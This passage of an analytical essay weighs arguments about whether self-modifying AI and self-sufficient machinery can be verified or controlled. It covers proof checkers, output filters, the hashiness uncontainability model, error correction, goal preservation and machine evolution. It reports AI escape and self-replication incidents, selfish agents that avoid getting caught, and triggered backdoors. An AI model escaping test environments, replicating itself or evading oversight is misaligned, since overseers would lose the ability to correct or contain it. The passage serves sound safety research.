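Rice's theorem still allows a sound test that can leave some cases undecided. Many programming languages come with a checker that rejects any program it can't verify, including some that would have run correctly.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* works out what such a gatekeeper can still guarantee. The gatekeeper needs a list, backed by machine-checkable evidence, that includes every program it must allow and none it must refuse. The list can omit safe programs that nobody needs. However, any reliable rulebook of n bits omits some acceptable program of about n bits. The proof constructs that program specifically to defeat the rulebook, and simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that such cases come from adversaries and are not typical.

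A hostile AI might write programs designed to get past the checker, but a reliable checker accepts only programs it has verified, so it would refuse any unsafe program. In one method, proof-carrying code, whoever submits a program must attach a proof that it is safe, and the checker only has to go through the proof line by line. As Gumbau Mezquita notes, the AI loses the ability to do safe things whose proofs are too long. Nobody knows how much less useful this would make the AI, and none of these theorems gives an estimate.

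Alfonseca and colleagues rejected this approach. They say formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains. A superintelligence would use a language that can express any program and would take the state of the world as input.

The point about language is weak, because a proof has to cover only a particular program, not everything its language can express. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. It is written in C, which people also use to write viruses. Still, the proof took about 20 person-years, counting the tools, for roughly 8,700 lines of code, and nobody has done anything like it for a large neural network. The point about the state of the world is more serious, and it affects even systems designed for verification.

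### Machines that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment: Machines that Halt*, accept Rice's theorem but argue that it is about arbitrary programs. Builders, they say, should therefore stop trying to align arbitrary AI after training it. They should instead start with a few components and operations that they have proved to be aligned, and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. This still allows infinitely many systems, each with a proof that it is aligned.

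Melo and colleagues define alignment using a judge, a function that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. Ordinary neural networks pass their input through a fixed number of layers, so they always finish. If the input has L bits, one could in principle run the network on all 2^L possible inputs and have the judge assess every output. Melo and colleagues suggest a filter instead, because checking every input would take too long for realistic input sizes. The judge assesses each output as the network produces it, and the system replaces any that fails with a harmless output chosen beforehand. The system therefore never releases an output that the judge rejects, whatever the network has learned.

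The guarantee can fail when the system runs in a loop. A language model does a fixed amount of computation to produce each word, but an agent that keeps calling the model may never stop. A judge that assesses one output at a time may also never assess the result as a whole. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter or similar mechanism to force the agent into a final state after a limited number of steps. They suggest about 32 possible final states, few enough for a group of experts to examine each one.

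Machinery that has to maintain itself indefinitely can't use this solution as it stands, but a safety proof doesn't require a machine to stop. For example, a traffic light controller must never show green to two crossing roads. Engineers prove that it starts in a safe state and that no step leads from a safe state to an unsafe one. The controller then stays safe even if it runs forever.

The judge is the harder problem. Melo and colleagues assume that somebody can supply it, but acknowledge that defining it is the main practical difficulty. A judge for traffic lights is easy to define. For the chip plant upstream of a town, the judge would have to determine whether "open valve 3" will poison anyone, possibly in combination with a thousand earlier outputs that were each acceptable. In the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, harm is a named operation that a checker could forbid, but harm in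 the real world has no such label.

### Finite computers

The halting problem concerns machines with unlimited memory, which nobody can build. A computer with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states. If it runs without new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever. It therefore either stops within 2^m steps or never stops, so whether it stops is decidable.

In practice this helps very little. A computer with 300 bits of memory, too few to store 40 letters of text, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues add that checking a computer in this way takes a much bigger computer, which would itself need checking. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* proves a similar limit on time. Any rule becomes decidable if it covers only a program's first T steps, but for some programs an infallible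 checker must itself run for almost T steps.

Replying in part to Melo and colleagues, Gumbau Mezquita agrees that safety is decidable for a single fixed, finite system. But a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no program can decide, for every safety rule of a certain general form, whether the rule holds in finite systems of every size. Gumbau Mezquita argues that AGI needs this broader guarantee because a system that modifies itself might become any of them. That requirement seems too strong, because machinery on Earth can use only a limited amount of matter, and any upper limit on size makes the number of possible systems finite and the question decidable again.

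The remaining problem is the amount of computation required. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects results of this kind. Verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Verification is harder still for one simplified version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that behaves dangerously only when it receives a trigger, which works like a secret password. It argues that no efficient alignment technique can remove this behaviour from every such system without making the system much simpler.

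These results rule out a fast method that works on everything, but, as Großmann acknowledges, they don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify. Builders don't have to find a secret trigger if they never put one in, though training might conceivably produce something similar by accident. The engineers of the traffic light kept its design simple, so the proof can cover all the states with a single argument instead of going through them one by one.

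### Machines that keep changing

A safety proof covers the program that someone checked, but a learning machine soon becomes a different program. Gumbau Mezquita treats self-modification as a rule Φ that turns each program x into its successor Φ(x). He proves that, for a broad class of such rules, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next modification will preserve its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the preservation of safety status, which, like safety itself, is a property of what the program does.

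Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. That goes beyond his theorem, which again concerns all programs at once. A thermostat could, for example, revise its target temperature every night based on what the household did that day, with a last line of code, which it cannot alter, that limits the target to between 15 °C and 25 °C. Its behaviour may keep changing for as long as it runs, but anyone who reads that line can see that the target will stay in range. He would call the thermostat narrow, and he allows that his theorem may not apply if builders restrict a system to a fixed set of permitted modifications. He also says that the theorem doesn't imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

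He also argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first. A weaker supervisor can observe only part of what the first AI does, so it will miss some violations. An equally capable one would need a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. However, his proof about weak supervisors covers only those that test a system's behaviour on a finite number of inputs. A supervisor that reads the code can establish facts about infinitely many inputs, as with the last line of the thermostat's program. Checking a proof is also usually far easier than finding one, so a small, fixed program can verify proofs that a much more intelligent system wrote.

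A learning machine could therefore stay within a verified class if part of it never changed and every modification had to pass through that part. Landry and Ellen can make two replies, both about the physical world. The first is that the proof for seL4 assumes the processor works correctly, but self-sufficient machinery has to replace its own processors repeatedly, using tools that also wear out. Only the text of the unchanging part would stay the same, and the assumption about the processor would have to be justified again after each replacement.

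The other reply is that in an open world, a system can become unsafe even though its code hasn't changed and the proof about it is still valid. Suppose the chip plant has a proof that it never releases more than one gram of solvent a day. Logic alone can't prove that one gram is harmless, and it may stop being harmless once another factory upstream starts releasing something that reacts with it. A verified system is safe only as long as its model of the world remains accurate about everything that could kill people. This limits what proofs can do, but the limit comes from ignorance about chemistry and ecology, and Turing's theorem doesn't show how large that ignorance is or whether more research could reduce it enough.

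### The hashiness model

Landry and Ellen need a theorem about control itself, and they have tried to get one with Anders Sandberg's help. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* describes the model that came out of five conversations between Landry and Sandberg. It is a project page that Ellen used to seek collaborators through the research programme AI Safety Camp.

The name comes from hash functions. A good hash function mixes its input so thoroughly that changing one bit changes about half the output bits, and the only known way to find the output is to run the function. As Sandberg describes it, the model represents both the AI and the system meant to keep it aligned as functions of strings of 0s and 1s. Each function has a circuit complexity (the number of basic logical operations needed to compute it) and a hashiness (how much it mixes information). The question is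 when the alignment function can keep the AI function producing a desired output.

The hoped-for theorem is that the resources needed for control become unattainable as the desired behaviour gets more complex and abstract. If only one output in 2¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and the AI function is perfectly scrambled, a controller that can only choose the inputs would have to try around 2¹⁰⁰ of them to find one that works. Step 5 requires a limit of this kind.

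To apply to real machinery, the theorem would also have to deal with two complications. First, a controller that can inspect outputs before they take effect doesn't need to predict them, as the filter proposed by Melo and colleagues shows, so the theorem would have to cover effects that nobody can inspect in time. Second, a function can be extremely scrambled in some respects and perfectly predictable in others. The hash function SHA-256, for example, always gives a 256-bit output. Landry and Ellen would have to show that being deadly to humans is among the scrambled properties, even in machinery whose builders tried to make that property predictable.

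The mathematics could also be difficult. A simple counting argument is enough to prove that most functions have no short description and no shortcut, but proving that any particular function lacks a shortcut is notoriously hard. A proof that some function is easy to compute but hard to reverse would settle P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. A theorem about most functions may be within reach, but it might not apply to the designs engineers use, because they don't choose them at random.

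According to the project page, dozens of academic results demonstrate fundamental limits to control, but "no theorem has been constructed in mathematical notation" that proves uncontainability from empirically sound premises. Landry had formalised the reasoning in a mixture of computer programs and his own analytical language, which by the page's own account is not accessible to other researchers. Conveying the model to Sandberg took eight hours of conversation. The plan was to draft at least one paper by the following April, and only then to extend the model to convergence on extinction.

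As of early December 2026, the paper on the subject by Sandberg, Kocoglu and Veron does not seem to have appeared. The page compares the difficulty of communicating the argument to the reception of Gödel's theorems, for which Gödel had to invent an unfamiliar language. But Gödel published a proof that other mathematicians could check. Uncontainability remains a conjecture until someone publishes a version of Landry's argument that others can check.

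## Whether small errors must add up to failure

Yampolskiy and Ellen also make an argument that doesn't rely on any theorem about computation. A machine that rewrites itself indefinitely has endless opportunities to go wrong. If some of its possible states would kill everyone, it has to avoid all of them for as long as it runs.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2024, Roman Yampolskiy compared controlling superintelligence to building "a perpetual safety machine". He said that people can recover from a hacked account by changing their password, but nobody can recover from extinction. He expects defenders to keep up for a while and then lose, because they have to protect an unlimited number of weak points and an attacker needs only one. Fridman objected that there is a big leap from a model doing something unintended to a model killing billions of people. Yampolskiy replied that the damage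 is limited only by the system's capabilities, so a system that could affect all of humanity could harm all of it.

Ellen argues that the machinery can change in many ways at any moment, and that each change makes more changes possible, so the number of possible histories grows without limit. If only a tiny fraction of the histories in which it keeps running are safe for humans, Ellen asks, won't it end up in an unsafe one?

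Small errors don't necessarily add up to failure. Nearly every possible sequence of turns of a steering wheel puts the car in a ditch, but most drivers get home because they don't turn the wheel at random. The fraction of possible paths that are safe matters less than how likely the machinery is to leave the safe ones.

### The comparison with perpetual motion

A perpetual motion machine stops because it loses energy to its surroundings and nothing replaces it. A machine with an outside energy supply can use some of that energy to correct errors. A refrigerator stays cold as long as it has electricity, and living things have been copying and repairing their genes for more than three billion years. Self-sufficient machinery would have sunlight or some other source of power. The minimum energy needed for correction is also very small. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes about 3 × 10⁻²¹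 joules, so less than a watt could in principle clear 10²⁰ wrong bits every second.

Ellen grants that the machinery would keep going, but says it would lose its potential to run as intended. He expects any correction mechanism to fail because of evolution among the parts. The comparison therefore illustrates his conclusion without supporting it.

Correction takes information as well as energy, since something has to indicate which state is the right one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, use this to argue that a society of AI agents cannot keep evolving, stay completely isolated and remain safe. In their model, Θ_t stands for the agents' parameters in round t, and π* for the pattern of outputs that humans would consider safe. In each round the agents generate a sample of text and retrain on that alone. Because nothing about π* comes in from outside, a standard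 theorem gives

I(π*; Θ_{t+1}) ≤ I(π*; Θ_t)

where I measures how much the parameters reveal about the human standard. The agents can lose this information but never regain it. Sampling is one way to lose it. If a safety behaviour appears in one output in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing it, and then nothing in the next round of training maintains it.

However, the two sides of the inequality can be equal, so it does not prove that any loss must occur. Agents that kept a copy of their original parameters would still have all the information they started with. Wang and colleagues recommend outside correction, and self-sufficient machinery could get some without human supervisors. For example, it could count people and test the air they breathe, though some of the evidence would arrive too late.

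### How risk accumulates

Let p_n be the chance that the machinery causes human extinction in year n, given that it has not done so already. The chance that it has not caused extinction after N years is

1 − P(N) = (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_N)

The years don't have to be independent, because each p_n is already conditional on the past. For small risks, 1 − p is close to e^(−p), so the product is close to e^(−(p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + …)). If every p_n is below 1, the chance of lasting forever is above zero exactly when the sum p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + … is finite.

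| Risk in year n | Survival after 500 years | After 10,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 every year | 95% | 37% | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 every year | 99.95% | 99% | 0 |
| 1% divided by n | 93% | 91% | 0 |
| 1% at first, halving every year | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Any constant risk eventually makes extinction certain. So does a risk that falls every year but too slowly, such as a risk of 1%/n in year n. Yampolskiy and Ellen are therefore right about infinite time, unless the risk falls fast enough. But what happens over infinite time is a poor guide to the next few centuries. A constant yearly risk of one in a million is eventually fatal, while people have a 98% chance of surviving forever if the risk starts at 1% and halves each year. Yet over 500 years, the constant risk is much safer.

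Yampolskiy's demand for zero bugs is also stricter than the arithmetic requires, since most bugs kill nobody. Ellen asks only for a sound guarantee that the risk stays below an acceptable limit over a set period, which he suggests in *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* could be about 500 years. If the limit is 1% over 500 years, a constant risk of 1 in 50,000 per year would meet it.

The guarantee is harder to establish. Suppose people watch the machinery for a century and nothing terrible happens. If the annual risk is constant, they can be 95% confident only that it is below about 3%. They would need about 150,000 uneventful years to be equally confident that it is below 1 in 50,000. A useful guarantee would have to come from understanding how the machinery works and how it could fail.

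### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Errors in a machine's components do not have to accumulate. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, showed how to keep them in check, in a set of lectures that he published in 1956. Suppose every component gives the wrong output with probability ε. Three copies of a circuit work on the same problem, and a further component outputs whatever most of them output. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the result of the vote is wrong with probability

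η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The expression 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong. The voting component adds errors of its own, because it is as unreliable as the rest. If ε is 8%, repeated voting brings the error rate to about 10%, where it stays. If ε is one sixth or more, the error rate drifts towards 50%, which is no better than chance.

Real circuits are less convenient than this. Von Neumann's proof for circuits in general required ε to be below 0.73%, and its construction roughly tripled the number of components for every extra step of the computation. A computation 160 steps deep would need about 10⁷⁶ times as many components.

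He therefore proposed multiplexing, a method that needs fewer components. It replaces each wire with a bundle of thousands, so that no single component decides the final answer. The bundle carries a 1 if nearly all its wires do and a 0 if hardly any do, and extra components regularly push it back towards one of these two states. He calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each wrong in 0.5% of its operations, would run for about eight hours between errors if it used bundles of 14,000 wires. With 17,500 wires per bundle, it would be 1,600 times as reliable.

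At that rate, adding about 330 wires to each bundle halves the chance of error. Machinery that added this many every century could halve its risk of this kind of failure each time, and the total risk would be finite. Von Neumann acknowledged that this was impractical with vacuum tubes, but modern components fail far less often and need far less redundancy.

The weak point is von Neumann's assumption that failures are independent, so that each component fails with a constant probability regardless of the time or what has happened before. He called this "an unrealistic assumption". He also warned that in a circuit with feedback, a mistake can return to the component that made it and persist. His remedy was to shuffle the wires in each bundle so that errors would not stay together.

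If three copies each fail 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, at least two fail together about 0.03% of the time. If a tenth of each copy's failures have a cause that affects all the copies at once, the figure rises to about 0.12%, and even a thousand copies could not bring it below 0.1%. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket carried two guidance computers with identical software. A number too large for the software to handle shut down the backup, the same fault shut down the main computer 72 milliseconds later, and the rocket broke up within seconds.

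Engineers can reduce shared failures by using different designs and suppliers, but they can't rule out a mistake common to every design. Errors would also not be independent if selection favoured certain ones, as Ellen expects.

### From a flipped bit to a whole economy

Ellen accepts that error correction works well for simple errors, but argues that it gets harder as machinery becomes more complex, because recognising an error takes more knowledge of the context.

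When a cosmic ray flips a bit in stored data, the machinery can compare the data with an intact copy and restore the bit without interpreting the data.

A program can go wrong even when none of its bits have been corrupted. Ellen gives the example of the word "kill" in a program's output, which might refer to the film *Kill Bill*, the blocking of a bill in parliament, or someone's death. A list of banned words can't distinguish these cases. A reference copy doesn't help either, because it contains the same program. The Ariane computers were running exactly the software their engineers had approved.

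Once the code learns, a difference from the reference copy is no longer a sign of error, because learning is supposed to change the code. The new version might contain a valuable discovery, a hidden fault, or both. The old version is still useful as a fallback and for comparing how the two behave on the same tests. But restoring it removes everything the machinery has learned since, some of which it may need.

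At the largest scale, errors arise from interactions between mines, refineries, power stations and data centres, all of which keep changing. Each may work as designed while their combined waste poisons a river. No reference copy of the river exists, and restoring the facilities' software would not remove the poison.

Copies are therefore not enough when an intact program meets conditions its designers did not foresee. But correction doesn't always need a copy. Aircraft inspectors look for cracks above a certain length rather than comparing a wing with a perfect one. Machinery could similarly keep temperature, oxygen and known poisons within ranges that people can survive. Ellen replies that "survival" is a leaky abstraction, a simple label that hides important details, and that it is unclear how anyone would track a whole economy's effects on it. This is a serious problem for a poison nobody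 has thought to test for, but much less so for oxygen.

### Who controls the controller

Like Gumbau Mezquita, Ellen argues that supervision leads to an endless regress. He reasons that a controller able to keep up with the machinery would have to keep learning and keep itself running, so it would become self-sufficient machinery itself or merge with the machinery it controls. He sees the same regress in error correction, where each mechanism that corrects errors needs another mechanism to correct its own.

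Von Neumann had already answered this question for random faults. In his design, the voting components fail as often as all the others, but the error rate stays low because later votes correct earlier ones, so no component has to be perfect. Gács (1986) extended this idea and concluded that reliable computation with unreliable components requires massive parallelism, because stored information decays wherever it is and many parts have to maintain it at the same time. In *Self-correcting two-dimensional arrays* (1989), he adds that a serial computer, which does one thing at a time, can be reliable only if some part of it is immune to faults.

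One of Ellen's readers proposed a redundant central controller with unchanging goals. It would have to be spread over many parts that repair one another, rather than built as one perfectly protected chip, and this seems feasible. It would also end the regress of controllers if everything else in the machinery were too limited to challenge it. Builders would have to get the controller right the first time, but nobody would have to keep checking whether its goals had changed.

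Like a verified program, an unchanging core is safe only while its model of the world stays accurate. If the model keeps learning, it may get worse at predicting which chemicals are poisonous. If the builders freeze the model too, it won't cover chemicals that the machinery invents later.

Ellen argues more generally that constraints reliable enough to fix in advance would limit how well the machinery could adapt, perhaps so much that it could not maintain itself. The reader agreed that this trade-off exists but asked for an argument about where the limit lies, which Ellen has not given. A core that enforced a hundred measurable safety limits might leave the machinery plenty of freedom to mine ore and make chips.

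### Preserving goals for millions of years

The best-known case for lasting stability is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They conclude that an institution could probably use AGI to keep pursuing almost any fixed set of values, good or bad, for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

According to Finnveden and colleagues, AGI would make it possible to store complex values digitally, and error correction would keep the record accurate. Copies in many places would protect it from local disasters, so only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could disrupt an institution that kept its record this way. If the institution keeps ten copies, each with an independent 1% chance of being lost in any year, and replaces lost copies annually, the chance of losing all ten in one year is 10⁻²⁰. Over a billion years, that adds up to only about 10⁻¹¹.

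Human institutions drift partly because their founders die and later members disagree about what the founders meant. An institution run by AI could restart a stored copy of the original system and ask it what it meant.

The case is simplest if an AI keeps its goals in a file separate from the rest of its thinking, because the institution could then protect the file while the AI keeps learning. Today's neural networks have no such file and store whatever goals they have in the same parameters as their knowledge, so new learning can change both. The institution might therefore have to restrict what its AI thinks about. Finnveden and colleagues mention an extreme version that would halt progress in philosophy by preventing all reasoning that could plausibly cause values to drift.

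Their argument is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that goals must drift. One of Ellen's readers raised a related objection, that his reasoning seems to prove too much because it suggests that no self-sufficient AI could keep any lasting preference except for its own survival. Ellen answers that a stored goal has no effect unless physical hardware carries it out. He expects selection among the hardware's parts to pull its actions away from the goal, even if the record of the goal stays perfect.

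### Trusting a successor

Preserving a goal is easier than ensuring a more capable version of a machine will act on it. *Tiling Agents*, a reference article on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent that builds a similar or slightly better version of itself, which then builds another, like tiles repeating across a floor. The problem is how the original agent can trust all its successors to keep similar goals.

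One answer is proof. Suppose an agent acts only when its axioms T prove that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't yet know what the successor will do, so it needs a general principle that whatever T proves safe really is safe. For any statement S, such as "this action is safe", the principle is

□S → S

where □S means "T proves S". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove □S → S only if it can already prove S. If T could prove the principle for every statement, it could therefore prove every statement, including that 1 = 2. The agent can establish in this way that a successor with weaker axioms is trustworthy, but that successor's own successor would have to be weaker still. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

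It rules out one kind of blanket trust but not other methods. An agent can still prove that a particular change is safe, for instance that a faster sorting routine gives the same results as the old one. It can also keep the same proof checker forever and improve everything else, but then it would never improve its own logic.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace proof with testing. Their starting point is the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. In their version, a candidate competes with the current program on fresh test cases and replaces it only if the evidence is strong enough. The k-th test may accept a change that is no improvement with a probability of at most

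α_k = δ / (k(k + 1))

These probabilities add up to at most δ, however many tests there are. With δ = 1%, the first test gets 0.5% and the second about 0.17%. The program can keep modifying itself forever, with at most a 1% chance of ever accepting a change that fails to improve it. This is a counterexample to the idea that a risk of error at every step makes eventual failure certain.

Without such a budget, errors add up quickly. In an experiment with 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each, Wu and colleagues found that 76.5% of the runs that relied on a brief screening test accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. Stricter tests need more data, but the amount needed grows slowly. By their formula, the millionth test needs only about three and a half times as many cases as the first to have a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of the same size.

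The guarantee assumes that the program cannot alter the tests, the rules for accepting a change or the record of the remaining budget, so these form another unchanging core. "Improvement" also means a higher average score under fixed test conditions, so a change could pass while causing a slow build-up of poison that the tests don't measure. The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists two related problems as open: keeping a system safe through a long series of updates, and evaluating it when the evaluator changes too.

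Slower change would make such a budget easier to keep. To hold the total risk at 1%, a machine that makes a thousand modifications could allow each a risk of 1 in 100,000, but one that makes a billion could allow each only 1 in 100 billion. A machine could delay a software upgrade for centuries if it had to, but it would have to replace worn-out hardware sooner, and no two replacement parts are exactly alike.

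## Whether the parts of a machine population would evolve

Because replacement parts differ slightly, some will last longer or work better than others. Landry and Ellen think this is enough for the machinery to evolve. Their critics mostly accept that some selection would occur among machines, but dispute how much and whether it would accumulate.

### The conditions for evolution

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals tend to resemble the ones they come from, and some variants leave more successors than others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that these conditions don't require genes and applies them to languages, car designs and AI agents. A stricter version adds that the trait must help cause the difference in success. If a flood destroys every machine in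 one valley, and those machines happen to be blue, blue machines become rarer, but their colour didn't cause the decline.

An equation published by George Price in 1970 gives the size of the change:

w̄·Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz)

- z is a part's value for some trait, and z̄ is the average over all parts.
- w is the number of successors a part leaves in the next round, and w̄ is the average. A part that survives counts as its own successor.
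- Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one round to the next.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance, the average of w × z minus w̄ × z̄. It is positive if parts with more of the trait leave more successors.
- Δz is the difference between a part and its own successors. E(w·Δz) is the average of w × Δz, so parts with many successors count for more.

Suppose a chip plant has 100 etching machines. Half use 1 litre of solvent an hour and half use 3 litres, so the average is 2. The 3-litre machines break down less often, and when the plant replaces all 100, it builds 60 of them and 40 of the 1-litre machines. Then w is 1.2 for the 3-litre machines and 0.8 for the others, and w̄ is 1. The average of w × z is (1.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1)/2 = 2.2, so the covariance is 2.2 − 2 = 0.2. If every new machine is an exact copy of the one it was modelled on, the last term is zero and average solvent use rises to 2.2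 litres an hour.

Suppose the plant also retunes each new machine to use 0.2 litres less than the machine it is modelled on. The last term becomes −0.2, so the average stays at 2 litres although selection is as strong as before. Even without retuning, the average could never pass 3 litres unless new variants appeared.

### Why near-perfect copies might not evolve

Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, uses a simpler form of Price's equation to argue that competition between replicators is not enough for evolution. Complex adaptations also need substantial variation, a lasting link between traits and reproduction, faithful inheritance and frequent births, all sustained over many generations. Corporations compete, but a spin-off may not much resemble its parent, because a company's character depends heavily on its senior officers. Long-lived stars are more likely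 to be visible tonight than stars that explode early, but they do not pass their longevity on to other stars.

Even with good inheritance, selection can be slow. In another essay from 2007, which Ellen quotes, Yudkowsky considers a gene that gives its bearers 3% more children. Chance usually eliminates such a gene while it is still rare, and it has only about a 6% chance of spreading to everyone. If it does spread, the number of generations it needs is about

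2 ln N / s

where N is the size of the population and s is the advantage. For 100,000 individuals, that is 2 × 11.5 / 0.03, or about 768 generations. The gene takes roughly half of that time to become common and the other half to displace the last of its rivals. A complex adaptation requires many such genes, often one after another. DNA lasts long enough for this because cells copy it with only about one error per 100 million letters in each generation.

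Yudkowsky also considers microscopic machines that copy themselves with digital accuracy. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, had suggested encrypting their instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble the whole text. An error would then almost always produce a useless device instead of a slightly different one, leaving hardly any variation for selection to act on. Some errors outside the instructions could still spread, as when a robot arm that fails to place one carbon atom builds another arm with the same fault. But Yudkowsky doubts that such faults would affect reproduction much. A device that needs one atom fewer might copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000. In a population of a trillion, its descendants would need roughly 200,000 years of non-stop copying to take over.

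He adds that the devices would soon run out of material and then almost stop reproducing. This does not apply to Ellen's machinery, whose parts wear out and need replacing indefinitely.

One reader replied that a single step of selection can be dangerous. Suppose each device has a separate circuit that stops it from copying itself without limit, and one device loses the circuit. Its offspring would multiply exponentially without evolving any new machinery. This seems right, and it supports Ellen's argument, since using more solvent or giving off more heat doesn't require a complex adaptation either.

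### Ellen's reply

Ellen's essay *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* is largely a reply to Yudkowsky's picture of evolution, in which random mutations spread from parents to children. Ellen argues that learning machinery has a much better source of variation, because it keeps computing new code from its existing code and sensor input, and selection then acts on the results.

Yudkowsky had already noticed something similar in corporations, where people design elaborate changes and bankruptcy then weeds out some of them. He gave the designers most of the credit. In Price's equation, the changes a learner makes to its successors belong in the term E(w·Δz), and their direction depends on the learner's aims. Learning can therefore make evolution much faster, but it can move the machinery away from danger as easily as towards it.

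Machines can also copy code from one another, much as bacteria pass genes to their neighbours, so a useful variant can spread without waiting for new hardware. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?*, however, that when developers freely borrow from one another, lines of descent become tangled and natural selection weakens. Both could be true, because copying could help useful code spread while weakening selection among the machines that run it. A good piece of code may reach every machine within a day, but the machine that had it first then has no advantage over the others.

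Encryption protects only the instructions, but Ellen also counts the physical layout of hardware as inherited code. He argues that manufacturing is noisy, that the resulting differences stay fixed in the material, and that in a fully automated industry the existing hardware affects what gets built next. This is the least convincing part of his reply, because evolution requires successors to inherit those differences, not just to be influenced by earlier hardware. If an irregularity in one transistor happens to improve a chip, the next chip will not have it, because the factory prints both from the same master pattern. Some differences could still be passed on. A flaw in the pattern would appear on thousands of chips, and a tool that helps to make similar tools might reproduce its own faults. Nobody has estimated how common such inheritable differences would be.

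Several readers asked how a single superintelligence could evolve if it had no rivals. Ellen answers that it would still contain a population of parts that wear out, and that some variants would be better than others at getting themselves maintained and copied. He says that denying this means assuming that none of quadrillions of variants ever has any advantage. He is right that this assumption is untenable, but critics can dispute his conclusion without it. Boudry and Friederich class the growth of cells in a body as a marginal case of natural selection, because a cell's survival there does not depend on its fitness. A machine economy that ordered parts according to a central plan might be similar, so much depends on who or what chooses the replacements.

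### Selection by breeders

Hendrycks considers selection among whole AI agents. Companies and armies compete, so they adopt and copy the agents that work best. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, and will generally perform better. Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, meaning that they spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. In animals, altruism evolves mainly between relatives or where partners can return favours, and Hendrycks expects neither to protect humans from far more capable AI. People do choose which AI to copy, but competition constrains them so tightly that Hendrycks sees little use in distinguishing their choices from natural selection.

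Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too. Breeders killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from breeding, and many breeds became gentle and obedient. Humans likewise decide which AI systems to train, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks starts from a definition of natural selection broad enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. Competition does not have to reward danger, either. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish airlines for crashes. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI.

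This is a good answer to the claim that competition alone makes AI selfish, but it is weaker where breeders cannot see what they are selecting. Boudry and Friederich mention that breeders have sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accidentally reactivating a dormant gene.

In 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Evolvable AI* distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. It argued that nobody centrally controls models that anyone can copy and modify. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* replied that year that selection by many uncoordinated people is still breeding, as it was for medieval crops and dog breeds. It added that AI is less likely to converge on selfishness when people select for different traits. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system whose coding agents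 modify themselves and produce offspring, uses tests that humans chose.

Müller and colleagues also object that breeders of cattle or sugar beet select for traits that don't affect human control, while AI developers select for intelligence, which might. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. But a chess program contains no information about the people who run it, so it is weak evidence about whether people could control machinery that runs an economy.

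In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) added in *Reply to Boudry* that people can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry points out in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders managed for millennia without understanding genetics. But breeders could tolerate many failures, because a vicious dog or a poisonous potato does not threaten everyone.

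### When humans stop choosing

Self-sufficient machinery could carry on without human breeders. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI could become very dangerous if it "went feral", meaning that it reproduced without human control, as escaped farm animals do. Boudry finds it plausible that this will happen at some point, by accident or malice. He thinks feral AI would be very hard to eradicate, because every attempt would leave behind the variants best at evading it, as antibiotics do with resistant bacteria.

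Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, either without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, one of Boudry's readers argued that the boundary between domesticated and feral had already collapsed. But evolution requires many rounds of copying with inherited differences, which an escape alone does not provide, and such software is not self-sufficient.

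Boudry doubts that feral AI would end the world. Makers of computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades without a catastrophe. He also expects docile AI to help hunt down the feral kind, though that defence requires someone to keep producing docile AI.

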